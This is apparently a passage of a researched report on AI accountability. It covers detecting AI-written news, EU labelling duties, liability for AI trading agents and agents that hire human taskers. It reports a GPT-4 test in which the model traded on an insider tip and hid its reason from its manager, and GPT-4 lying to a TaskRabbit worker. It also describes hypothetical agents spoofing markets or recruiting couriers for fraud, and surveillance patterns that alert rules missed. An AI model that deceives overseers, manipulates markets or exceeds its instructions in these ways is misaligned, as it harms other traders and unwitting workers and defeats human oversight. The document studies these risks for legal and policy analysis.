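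Some of the researchers work for Pangram, which gains from a finding that AI text is widespread. They compared its labels with those of its competitor GPTZero on 1,000 articles. The labels matched for about 98% of the articles that Pangram had classified as human, but for only 78% of those it had classified as AI-generated. The study might therefore have found somewhat fewer AI-generated articles if it had used GPTZero. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found a substantial rise in AI use across more than 40,000 articles from national, local and college news outlets. It used GPTZero and two other detectors, none of them Pangram's.

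A count like this is more reliable than a verdict on any one article. The researchers warn against treating a label as an accusation, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) recommends treating a detector's score as a noisy measurement. Even a correct label describes only the wording. It leaves out most of what matters for responsibility, such as who chose the story, whether the reporter made any calls, and whether an editor compared the draft with the evidence. An article that a reporter researched for a month and then had a model write up could get the same label as one that nobody read before publication.

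Newer tools can separate some of these cases. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose AI models who wrote the prose of each document and who decided what to say. On 860 documents, the best model averaged 94% accuracy on the prose and 97% on the ideas. The same method might distinguish a news article that presents a reporter's own findings in a model's words from one that a model also planned. It would not show whether anybody checked the facts.

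The most recent figure for news comes from the same researchers, who ran Pangram on 1,000 articles published in late 2026. It labelled 812 of them human and found some sign of AI in the rest, almost 19%. That is twice the share from the summer of 2025, but the researchers used a newer version of the detector, and the articles were used to test detectors, not to represent American newspapers. AI use in newspapers has probably grown, but we can't tell from these two figures by how much.

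Counts from elsewhere differ widely. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that about half of new English-language web articles were mostly written by AI, a share that has barely changed since early 2025. That sample includes lists and other web pages that newspapers wouldn't print. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimated that AI had revised about 2.5% of the news in three Turkish newspapers, with no steady rise since 2023. Because that share is so low and flat, part of it could be classifier error.

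### The EU's labelling rule

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to label text that an AI generated or altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. In a newsroom, the deployer is normally the media company. Its staff do not count as separate deployers, nor do freelancers who operate the AI on its behalf and under its control, so the reporter named in the byline has no duty under this article to label the text.

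The European Commission interprets the rule in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, approved on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, courts, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may debate. Its reading covers a newspaper's AI-generated summary of a town council's decision, but not a fantasy novel or private correspondence, so a letter like the one from Everett's mayor would need no label even in Europe.

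A publisher can leave the label off if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission takes human review to mean that someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text, at minimum by checking its facts. It takes editorial control to mean that an editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. A spell-check, a written policy, a review by another AI or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" is not enough. Cigna's doctors allegedly gave refusals the same kind of cursory approval.

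Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The publisher must make the name and contact details of the responsible person, company or position easy to find, but listing them in a website's terms and conditions is enough.

A substantive change by an AI after the review also voids the exception. Suppose a reporter has a model draft an article from the minutes of a council meeting. An editor compares every figure with the minutes, phones a councillor about one of them and approves the text, which can then be published without a label. If another AI tool later rewrites the article to shorten it for the website, the new version needs a label unless somebody reviews it too. Many news sites add automatic summaries to finished articles, so the label requirement could apply even to publishers whose reporters never use AI.

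It is less clear how much checking an ordinary newspaper must do. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, commits signatories to having suitable policies for human review. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, notes that media companies may qualify for the exception by applying their existing editorial procedures "as appropriate". At a small paper, the existing procedure for a short item may be one quick read by an editor, which should not qualify if fact-checking is the minimum.

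The rule does little about invented reporters. A magazine that buys an article without knowing that an AI wrote it is probably not the deployer. The Commission takes that view of a company that hires an advertising agency and has no say in whether the agency uses AI. The duty to label would then fall on the freelancer, who is the person hiding the AI's role. An article whose facts the magazine had checked thoroughly would probably need no label even if its named author did not exist, because Article 50(4) covers how the text was produced, not whose name is on it.

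### Does the exception reward editing or signing off?

In its favour, the exception gives publishers a reason to edit. Studies that Russell and colleagues cite found that readers trust a text less once they learn that a machine wrote it. If every AI-drafted article needed a label, an editor who verified each figure would lose as much trust as a website that verified nothing. The exception lets the careful editor avoid that loss, and readers can find out who answers for the article. This seems a fair exchange for a report on a council meeting, since readers mainly need it to be right.

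Readers cannot tell whether a publisher has checked an article. One without a label may be the work of a reporter, an AI draft that an editor checked line by line, or an AI draft that somebody approved unread. Mohit Iyyer, one of the researchers behind the newspaper audit, said of American papers in the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* that readers "generally don't have a way to know". Because people distrust AI text, a publisher benefits from checking it, but also from pretending to have checked it. Pretending is quicker, since a sign-off takes a few seconds and a fact-check might take an hour.

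Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national authority, which can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure. A detector's result would not settle a complaint, because the exception allows AI text. The authority would have to find out whether somebody reviewed the text. It can ask publishers how they comply, and those that have not signed the code can expect more questions. Version histories and an editor's notes would be good evidence, but a state body that reads a newsroom's notes could expose confidential sources. That risk is a serious reason to let newspapers rely on their own procedures, and it may also keep enforcement light. Before the guidelines were final, Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that much would depend on how the authorities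 assess compliance in practice.

An authority could test a publisher's claim of human review without access to the newsroom. Like the American researchers, it could take a sample of the publisher's unlabelled articles, run a detector over them, and check the facts in those the detector flags. A few errors would not disprove the claim, because honest reviewers miss things. But a publisher with false claims in 41% of its AI-drafted articles would find it hard to argue that somebody had checked their facts. The test would take a lot of work and would miss unreviewed articles that happened to be accurate.

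Publishers could also tell readers more than the law requires. A line such as "Drafted with AI from the council's minutes and checked by [editor's name]" would disclose how the article was written and who reviewed it. It would not prove that the review happened, but the editor would be putting their name to a specific claim, which is riskier than saying nothing. Whether readers would trust such an article more than one with only an AI label is an open question, and publishers have little reason to find out while they can legally say nothing. Russell and colleagues more modestly suggest that newspapers publish which uses of AI they disclose, that reporters log their own use, and that guest contributors state in writing how they used it.

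### When a person passes on the AI's words

Article 50(1) of the Act, which covers conversations, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty applies only if the system communicates with people directly and not through a human intermediary. A press officer is such an intermediary if they put a reporter's questions into a chatbot, read the replies and email them under their own name. So was the woman in the echoborg experiment who spoke a chatbot's replies aloud.

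Article 50(4) does not help the reporter either, because an email to one person is not a publication. The chatbot's words can then reach readers as a quotation from a person. This seems to have happened at a Californian newspaper in the American audit. Pangram labelled the article human-written, but the article contained an AI-generated quotation. A source had probably supplied it, and the reporter may never have known that AI wrote it.

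The European Commission tries to stop companies from using a token human to avoid the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. If an AI answers the press office's emails by itself, the duty still applies even if an officer could step in. A reply is exempt only if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the main partner in the conversation.

The guidelines are stricter about AI agents that deal with people while booking, buying, negotiating or handling correspondence. Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to the person who instructs it when it reaches key steps, such as asking for authorisation or reporting a result. An agent that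 emails a company's response to a reporter would therefore have to identify itself and name the company, but a press officer who reviewed the same response and sent it under their own name would not have to mention the agent.

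## Who answers when an AI trades in a person's name?

Someone whose AI agent buys shares overnight may not learn what it bought until the next morning, whereas a press officer can read a chatbot's reply before passing it on. The account and the money are theirs, so they are legally the buyer, even if they have never heard of the company. If the shares fall, the customer's contract with the broker largely settles who bears the loss. It is much harder to say who answers if the agent manipulates the market, because many of the US rules against manipulation depend on what somebody intended.

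### One order at Robinhood

The US broker Robinhood, which is popular with small investors, launched Agentic Trading in May 2026. Customers can connect an AI agent from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and have it trade for them. At launch the agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood (2026) said options, futures and other products would follow.

Suppose a customer opens an agentic account, puts in $2,000, connects an agent and asks it to build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives a nearly identical request as an example. The agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the new one. It reads the news and chooses a company and an amount. The tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* then let it fetch prices, simulate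 an order to check for warnings, and place the order.

| Step | The customer's practical control | Robinhood's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the account | Decides how much money the agent can use | The customer may lose the entire investment |
| Connect an agent | Chooses the agent, but cannot inspect how its model works | Robinhood does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents |
| Set approvals | Can ask to see each trade first, or waive this | An agent with a waiver can trade without confirmation |
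| Let the agent choose | Little, unless the customer checks its research | The agent may misread instructions or use outdated information |
| Place the order | A veto if approvals are on, otherwise a notice afterwards | "all investment decisions are yours" |
| Stop the agent | Can disconnect it at any time | The agent may be hard to monitor or stop in real time |

The phrase "all investment decisions are yours" fits some instructions better than others. In another of Robinhood's examples, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a particular share whenever it falls by 2% in a day. The customer has made that decision, and the agent only carries it out. In the portfolio example, the agent picks the companies, and a customer who has waived approval is fronting for its choices.

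Approval gives customers effective control if there are few trades and they look up each company before agreeing. That becomes harder as the agent does more. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by late September customers had opened over 150,000 agentic accounts and that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, though the figure presumably includes requests for data as well as orders. A customer who spent half a minute on each would need an hour and 40 minutes a day.

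Robinhood's safeguards limit the damage. The separate account caps what the agent can spend, and customers are notified of every trade, can watch the agent's activity live and can disconnect the agent with one tap. At launch, the adjustable spending limits and compulsory approvals applied to a related credit card, not to trading. In September Robinhood added its own agents, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can limit how much these agents trade at a time, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that approvals are on by default.

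Disconnecting an agent may not undo what it has started. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered only employees who tested the company's own agent before its release, warned that switching the agent off would not cancel orders it had already submitted. The same problem arises with any agent that acts faster than its owner.

A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni (*Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, 2026) that customers are "solely responsible" for how they build their agents and for what the agents do. Most customers choose a ready-made model and type a request, so they hardly build anything. Still, it seems fair for them to bear ordinary losses, because they chose to use an agent, set its goal and would have kept the profits. A broker that had to insure every customer against a bad stock pick would also not offer the service.

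The case is weaker for Robinhood's own agents, because the company selects the models and supplies the tools. According to Roberts, Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that using one is like asking the internet or a friend, though a friend usually can't place the order. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, think it is unsettled whether such a system gives investment advice in the legal sense. If it does, it is also unclear whether the adviser is the agent's developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool.

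### "Buy cheaply"

Losses mostly stay within the customer's account, but manipulation harms other traders. A common form is spoofing, which US futures law defines as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel" before the trade goes through. The false orders make supply or demand look larger than it is, so other traders adjust their prices.

For example, an agent might trade oil futures for an owner who wants ten contracts, each for 1,000 barrels, and types only "buy cheaply". Oil is at $80.00 a barrel. The agent offers to sell 300 contracts at just above that price. Other traders see what looks like a large seller and lower their prices to $79.95. The agent buys its ten contracts, saving its owner $500, and withdraws the offer to sell.

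Placing and cancelling a large order is not illegal in itself. Traders often cancel orders because prices have moved or they have changed their minds. A cancelled order counts as spoofing only if the trader already planned to cancel it when placing it. Fraud rules similarly require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness.

When people used ordinary trading programs, prosecutors could look for that state of mind in the instructions. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US ban on spoofing, had hired a programmer to write his software. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy". In the oil example, neither the owner nor anyone else gave such an instruction.

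An agent might write in its log that it plans to push the price down with an order it will then withdraw. If a human trader wrote that, it would be close to a confession. But nobody can convict a model, and the log entry doesn't show that the owner shared that intention or even read the entry.

### What each party knew

The owner knew the goal and may have known that the purchase went through at a good price, but would have had to study the order history to notice the 300 contracts.

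The broker could see the large offer and its withdrawal, though it may not have known about the instruction. Robinhood says it does not monitor outside agents, but that its support staff can review what a customer asked for and what the agent did. So a broker may be able to work out what happened after a complaint, even if it noticed nothing at the time.

The agent's developer knew how it was built and perhaps how it had behaved in tests. The model provider, which may be the same company, knew in general that models sometimes pursue a goal by improper means. Its servers may have processed the whole exchange without any employee reading it.

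A case based on intent would therefore probably fail against all four. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a toolmaker, Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built software for Navinder Sarao, a trader who had pleaded guilty to spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. A company that supplies a general-purpose model is much less directly connected to the order than Thakkar, who had built a particular feature for a particular customer.

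Recklessness is easier to prove, but probably not on the first day. An owner who types "buy cheaply" has no obvious reason to expect a false sell order. If the broker warns them on Monday and they leave the agent running unchanged on Tuesday, they are ignoring a known danger. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, has a rule against manipulative schemes that covers reckless as well as intentional conduct. Its 2013 guidance on spoofing requires more than recklessness, so the anti-spoofing rule might not apply even on Tuesday, unless the owner kept the agent running because they liked how it was getting its prices.

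This gives the owner a reason not to check what the agent does. In the dice experiments described earlier, people got more dishonest results from a machine by setting it a vague goal. A trader could do the same by asking for a low price and never opening the log. Robinhood tells customers to monitor their agents, but a duty under a contract with a broker is different from a duty to the people on the other side of the trade.

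Failure to supervise is the easiest case to make because it does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation. In 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, without having to show that anyone meant to disrupt trading. In the oil example, a regulator could ask whether the broker had checks that would catch a 300-contract offer from a customer who wanted to buy ten. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer, told Adoni that "The AI did it" is no defence for inadequate surveillance.

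But duties to supervise fall mainly on registered firms. A private customer usually has no such duty, and an AI developer may have none unless it counts as a broker or adviser. The broker could have to answer for the behaviour of another company's model, though it is also the only one of the four that sees every order before it reaches the market.

European law relies less on intent. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK largely kept after Brexit, an order can be manipulative if it gives or is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. A trader can defend it by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. The offer to sell 300 contracts would probably qualify as manipulation, whatever the owner intended. That closes a gap in enforcement, but it could make the owner a moral crumple zone, answering for a tactic they had neither chosen nor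 noticed.

A contract can't resolve this. Robinhood's employee testers accepted full responsibility for any spoofing by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". That clause may decide which party pays the other, but it can't establish the intent that a statute requires, and a regulator is not a party to it.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a deal

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem about knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which the trading firm B2C2 used a program to buy and sell automatically. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut part of its platform off from outside price data, and most of the usual orders disappeared. The platform's software then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, at whatever price was available.

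The available price came from B2C2, whose program used a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, when it had too little market data. This was about 250 times the going rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers on the other side had traded by mistake. In contract law, one side's mistake can cancel a deal if the other side knew about it. But no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the court looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had foreseen that only someone making a mistake would accept the price, and had meant to profit from that. He had put the price in as a precaution, so the trades stood and B2C2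 won its claim for breach of contract.

The majority confined its reasoning to programs that always produce the same output from the same input. For these, the programmer's state of mind is a reasonable substitute, because the programmer chose the rule that produced the trade. Nobody chose such a rule in the oil example. The owner typed two words, and the model's developers trained it on a huge range of material without thinking about oil futures. A court that looked for the knowledge of whoever programmed the agent might find that nobody knew anything relevant.

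Jonathan Mance, the one dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a test works better for AI agents because it can be applied to an order that no human foresaw. It would also remove some of the benefit of not checking what an agent is doing. However, the case concerned a mistake in a private contract, and a court dealing with manipulation would have to follow the wording of the relevant statute.

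### How models behave when they trade

These problems would matter less if agents rarely did anything that looked like manipulation. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each of 1,680 sessions, a model saw the current orders once every simulated minute for 12 minutes and decided what to do. In half of the sessions it had to buy a fixed quantity at low cost, and in the other half it acted as a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.

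Some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Some also had automatic gates, which blocked orders that were too large or would trade against the model's own orders. Software then searched the records for suspicious patterns, including large orders that a model cancelled after trading on the opposite side.

The buying task is close to an instruction to "buy cheaply", and neither model set off an alert in its 840 sessions. In many of those sessions a large order could move the price, so the models could have gained from bluffing. This is good evidence that these models do not readily start spoofing when given an ordinary request to buy.

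Market making had more problems. Without gates or a reminder, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, because a new order matched one it had left open. With the reminder, this fell to 2 of 30. Haiku did it in 3 of its 240 sessions without gates. Regulators watch for such trades because people can use them to fake activity, but here they look like carelessness. The logs would look much the same if the trades were deliberate, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of purpose.

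The gates brought the number of alerts to zero by blocking every trade between a model's own orders, so the zero doesn't show whether the model has become more careful. Sonnet also completed about 15% less of its two-sided trading with the gates, mostly because they limited how many prices it could quote at once. The reminder reduced Haiku's trading too, with no detectable reduction in alerts.

When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to devise trades that would evade surveillance, it refused all 240 times, but an ordinary search program found patterns that the alert rules missed. The study covers two models from one company in a market the researchers built, and 7 to 8% of the sessions were incomplete. Behavior too rare to appear in 840 sessions could still produce regular incidents among 150,000 accounts.

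An older experiment gave a model much stronger reasons to misbehave. In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for an invented firm. The manager demanded better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It used the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and when it reported the trade to its manager, it nearly always hid the real reason.

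In a real firm, that manager might have repeated the false explanation to a regulator in good faith. A human front can ask an agent to explain itself and still be misinformed, so the firm also needs evidence independent of the agent's explanation, such as a record of the messages the agent received before it traded.

Later tests found related behaviour in other models. In 2024 researchers at the Bank of Italy asked several models to play the head of a financial firm who could secretly use customers' money to pay the firm's debts, and the models differed widely in how willing they were to do it. In 2025 another Apollo team used the insider-trading scenario with Meta's Llama 3.3. A simple detector that read the model's internal activity could distinguish deceptive from honest answers very well in the team's tests, but the researchers did not consider it reliable enough to be a defence on its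 own.

All of these models are old, and newer ones may behave better. The TradeGauntlet sessions do not show whether they do, because the models in them received no secret tip and had no impatient manager.

### What regulators expect

US regulators have mostly said that existing duties continue to apply. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, published in May 2026, a few weeks before Robinhood's launch, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) said that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime. The principle clearly covers a bank that runs its own trading agent, but when a customer connects an agent, the broker can argue that it did not deploy the tool. Robinhood would find that argument harder to make for the agents it now offers in its own app.

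In June, a group of House Democrats led by Foster and Sherman (2026) asked Atkins whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the broker's duties, what liability AI developers have, and when a developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They wanted answers by 31 July. The anonymous blogger elmerdata.ai (2026) could find no public reply by 13 August, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*

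The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reported in April that the CFTC's enforcement director had put spoofing within one of the agency's five priority areas. The agency's chairman said in May that rules on how exchanges and other regulated firms use AI might follow (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). The Husch Blackwell lawyers point out that the CFTC has long held firms responsible for their trading algorithms but has not explained how rules that require intent apply to a system that chooses its own tactics.

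FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, is more cautious about agents that firms use. Its 2027 oversight report suggests keeping them out of trading and payment systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. Yet some products give customers' agents the trading access that FINRA suggests withholding from firms' agents.

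The EU's markets authority, ESMA, issued a briefing for supervisors in February 2026 that covers "AI-based algorithmic trading systems". Adoni describes it as the clearest guidance so far, though it does not deal fully with customers' agents. Aristidou thinks existing rules on algorithmic trading could apply when an agent decides the price, quantity or timing of an order. Those rules require investment firms to test and monitor their systems. She notes that the AI Act does not class such trading as high-risk, so the Act's requirement for effective human oversight would not apply.

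Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has gone furthest in questioning whether a human can approve everything. In her June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said that having a person check every step an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic" and that better frameworks for accountability may be necessary. She raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse. She worried that trading agents could all react in the same way to the same event and make a stressed market more volatile. That worry seems reasonable, since Adoni found that nine of ten major brokers and platforms that let customers connect agents allow Claude.

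A kill switch can stop a crash, but somebody still has to answer for it. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime identifies that person in advance by requiring financial firms to record which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area if it can show that they did not take the steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken. Firms must also certify each year that the staff who approve and monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

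A case from 2023 suggests how this might work for AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 over the bank TSB's 2018 move to a new computer system, which locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca was TSB's chief information officer at the time, and the regulator found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier behind the move. An executive who relied on a vendor's assurances when letting an AI agent trade could face a similar case.

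This approach depends on what a manager did about testing, limits and monitoring before anything went wrong, so there is no need to find somebody who intended a particular order. It applies to someone with the authority and budget to do those things, which makes it much fairer than blaming a junior trader who watched a screen. But it covers only regulated financial firms, not a private customer who typed "buy cheaply" or an AI company that only supplied the model.

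## What happens when an AI recruits people to act for it?

An AI agent with a brokerage account can buy shares, but it needs a person to collect a parcel or knock on a door. It can hire one if it has a way to pay and a login for a site where people sell their labour. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls these people taskers. The people at the other end of the errand see only the tasker. Unlike a customer who knowingly has an AI trade for them, the tasker may not know who or what is giving the orders, or what the errand is for.

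### From job post to payment

RentAHuman, a website built for AI agents to recruit people, opened in early February 2026. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani developed it, and it looks like a bare-bones version of freelance sites such as Fiverr. The main difference is that an agent can connect to it directly, without clicking through web pages.

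The agent posts a job with a description, a place and a price, and people apply. It can also search the profiles and book somebody. The site holds the payment in escrow until the job is finished. The tasker runs the errand and sends proof, such as a photo. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that taskers are paid only when the agent is fully satisfied, and that they receive the money by crypto wallet, through the payment company Stripe or as credit on the site.

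One listing that Krook quotes began "My human David needs someone to meet him". The tasker was to stand at the door of a members' club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 and hand David a cold Pepsi. A person still has to set up this kind of arrangement, because the agent needs someone's card details or login before it can pay anybody.

Humans arranged much of the first well-known case. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was testing GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, had the model get a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The researchers suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 had no working web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and described the pages to it. GPT-4 wrote the messages to the worker. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, it replied with a lie of its own, that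 it had a vision impairment. It did not come up with the plan to hire somebody and could not have carried it out alone.

### Many profiles, few jobs

RentAHuman's publicity is mostly about how many people have signed up. On startup investor Y Combinator's page *RentAHuman*, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises over 787,000 profiles.

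Reporters who looked for work from AI agents found very little. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes how Reece Rogers of Wired offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He earned nothing in two days.

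The German newspaper Die Zeit reported more details. According to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a retelling by a company that sells AI tools, researcher Christopher Helm found the site's internal data open to anyone and downloaded it. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings. Helm contacted hundreds of users, some of whom had paid $10 a month for a "verification" that was supposed to show them to agents more often. None had ever received a job. At that price, 2,000 subscribers would produce the revenue Liteplo claimed, even if no one had completed an errand.

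Die Zeit also spoke to three people who had said publicly that a bot named Memeothy hired them. All three had approached the bot first and had dealt with it through private messages on X.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. The listings had room for 12,049 workers and had drawn at least 29,953 applications. Only 0.8% or 2.4% of the places were filled, depending on which of the paper's two totals is right. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

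Helm's figure of zero and the few filled places could both be right. An agent can book a person directly or post a job for applicants, and the bookings column may count only direct bookings. By either count, very few people had worked for an agent through the site in its first weeks.

Most of the listings did not come from agents either. About two-thirds came through the ordinary web page, and the other 99 came through the software connections, which a person can also use. Some of those 99 look automated. One account, which at times used the name Claude, posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Another account's jobs told workers to phone a public library and send the answers to an address that only a program on the poster's computer could read. This is good evidence of software, but a person may well have written it and chosen the jobs.

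The site's most visible successes were publicity for the site. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that holding a sign in public had become the typical job. It mentions a man at a famous Tokyo crossing whose poster said that an AI had hired him to hold it. He was not really a human front, since the poster disclosed the AI's role.

These counts date from February and March 2026, and use may have grown since. RentAHuman now offers sign campaigns, comparisons of product designs and data collection, which a business might pay for. Krook expects agents to also use established sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, where many people already do paid work for strangers and an agent might look like any other customer.

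### Dividing a crime into errands

Some of the February listings were for jobs a careful person would refuse. One poster offered $12 to $15 for each new Gmail account, with up to 100 places. Another offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to pose as someone else in job interviews and daily team meetings. These are old kinds of fraud, and Mehta and Deshkumar attribute the clearest cases to human operators who used the site to recruit.

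Krook is more worried about jobs that look harmless. Suppose someone wants to rob a bank and leaves the planning to an agent. The agent hires one person to rent a van, another to drive it to a certain street and a third to teach lock-picking. Each errand is legal, and the people hired don't know what connects them. The case is simple if the user ordered the robbery, because the user intended it and is guilty. Krook's harder cases are those where nobody can show that a user intended the crime.

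In the first, a user types "make me lots of money" and goes away. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people online to register the company and run its meetings. The user comes back weeks later and is horrified. In the second, the user hides behind a shell company or an untraceable connection, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed its instructions or exceeded them. In the third, an agent passes work to other agents, which hire the taskers. Krook compares this to terrorist cells because each branch knows only its own part. The table gives his view of who would be criminally liable, mainly under English law.

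| Scenario | User | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds lawful instructions | No, had no criminal intent | No, did not foresee the crime | Depends on what they knew |
| User is anonymous | No, cannot be identified | Unlikely, without logs to show what went wrong | Depends on what they knew |
| Team of agents hires taskers | Depends on intent | Very unlikely, too many interactions to foresee | Depends on what they knew |

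Krook counts 20 combinations of a party and a scenario, including two scenarios left out here, and finds clear liability in one and none in nine. Those nine make the liability gap look wider than it is, because five concern the AI agent itself, which no court could convict. He also treats the first user as blameless, though a user who had seen the agent break the law before would be in a weaker position. But the table does show that the tasker is the only person who might be convicted in every scenario. When the user is anonymous, the tasker may also be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to hold the tasker responsible. The tasker would then be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

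### Three couriers

Criminal law already has a rule for people who unknowingly carry out someone else's crime. It treats such a person, called an innocent agent, as a kind of tool, and the guilt falls on whoever used them. In an old English case, a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know about the poison and handed the apple to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, and his wife was not guilty.

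Suppose an AI agent buys phones with stolen card numbers and offers a courier $25 to collect a parcel from a locker and post it abroad.

A courier who doesn't know about the crime is an innocent agent and commits no offence. If a user told the AI to steal, the user is guilty in the same way as Saunders. If the AI turned to fraud by itself after a lawful instruction, no one is guilty under this rule, because no human knew about the stolen cards as Saunders knew about the poison.

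A courier's position is less certain if they suspect something, perhaps because the pay is oddly high or the agent asks for a false name on the label. Krook says that a tasker who follows a "don't ask questions" approach may count as knowing, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as a guilty mind. Liability also depends on the offence. In England, handling stolen goods requires knowing or believing that they are stolen, so suspicion alone is not enough. Suspicion can be enough for money laundering, which covers stolen goods as well as money. A courier who suspects that the parcel holds stolen phones and posts it abroad anyway could therefore be guilty of laundering, even if not of handling.

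A courier who knows the phones are stolen is guilty, even if the order came from software. Krook cites a 1950 ruling that a helper must know at least "the essential matters" of the offence, and this courier does. He adds that a helper can be guilty even when the person they helped is not. The courier's guilt seems clear because the courier handles the stolen goods personally. It is less clear whether somebody who only rents a computer to an agent that then steals is guilty, because in the cases Krook relies on, another human being did the forbidden act.

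In practice the three couriers may be hard to tell apart, because each collected the same parcel and each will say they knew nothing. The messages and the job listing would be the best evidence, so a tasker would be wise to keep copies of both.

### Krook's reforms

Krook would not punish the AI, partly because a user could open a new chat and carry on. He would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable for harm to the public and for large-scale risks. Strict liability applies even to someone who neither intended the harm nor was careless. He also proposes strict liability for users and taskers where the danger has become common knowledge.

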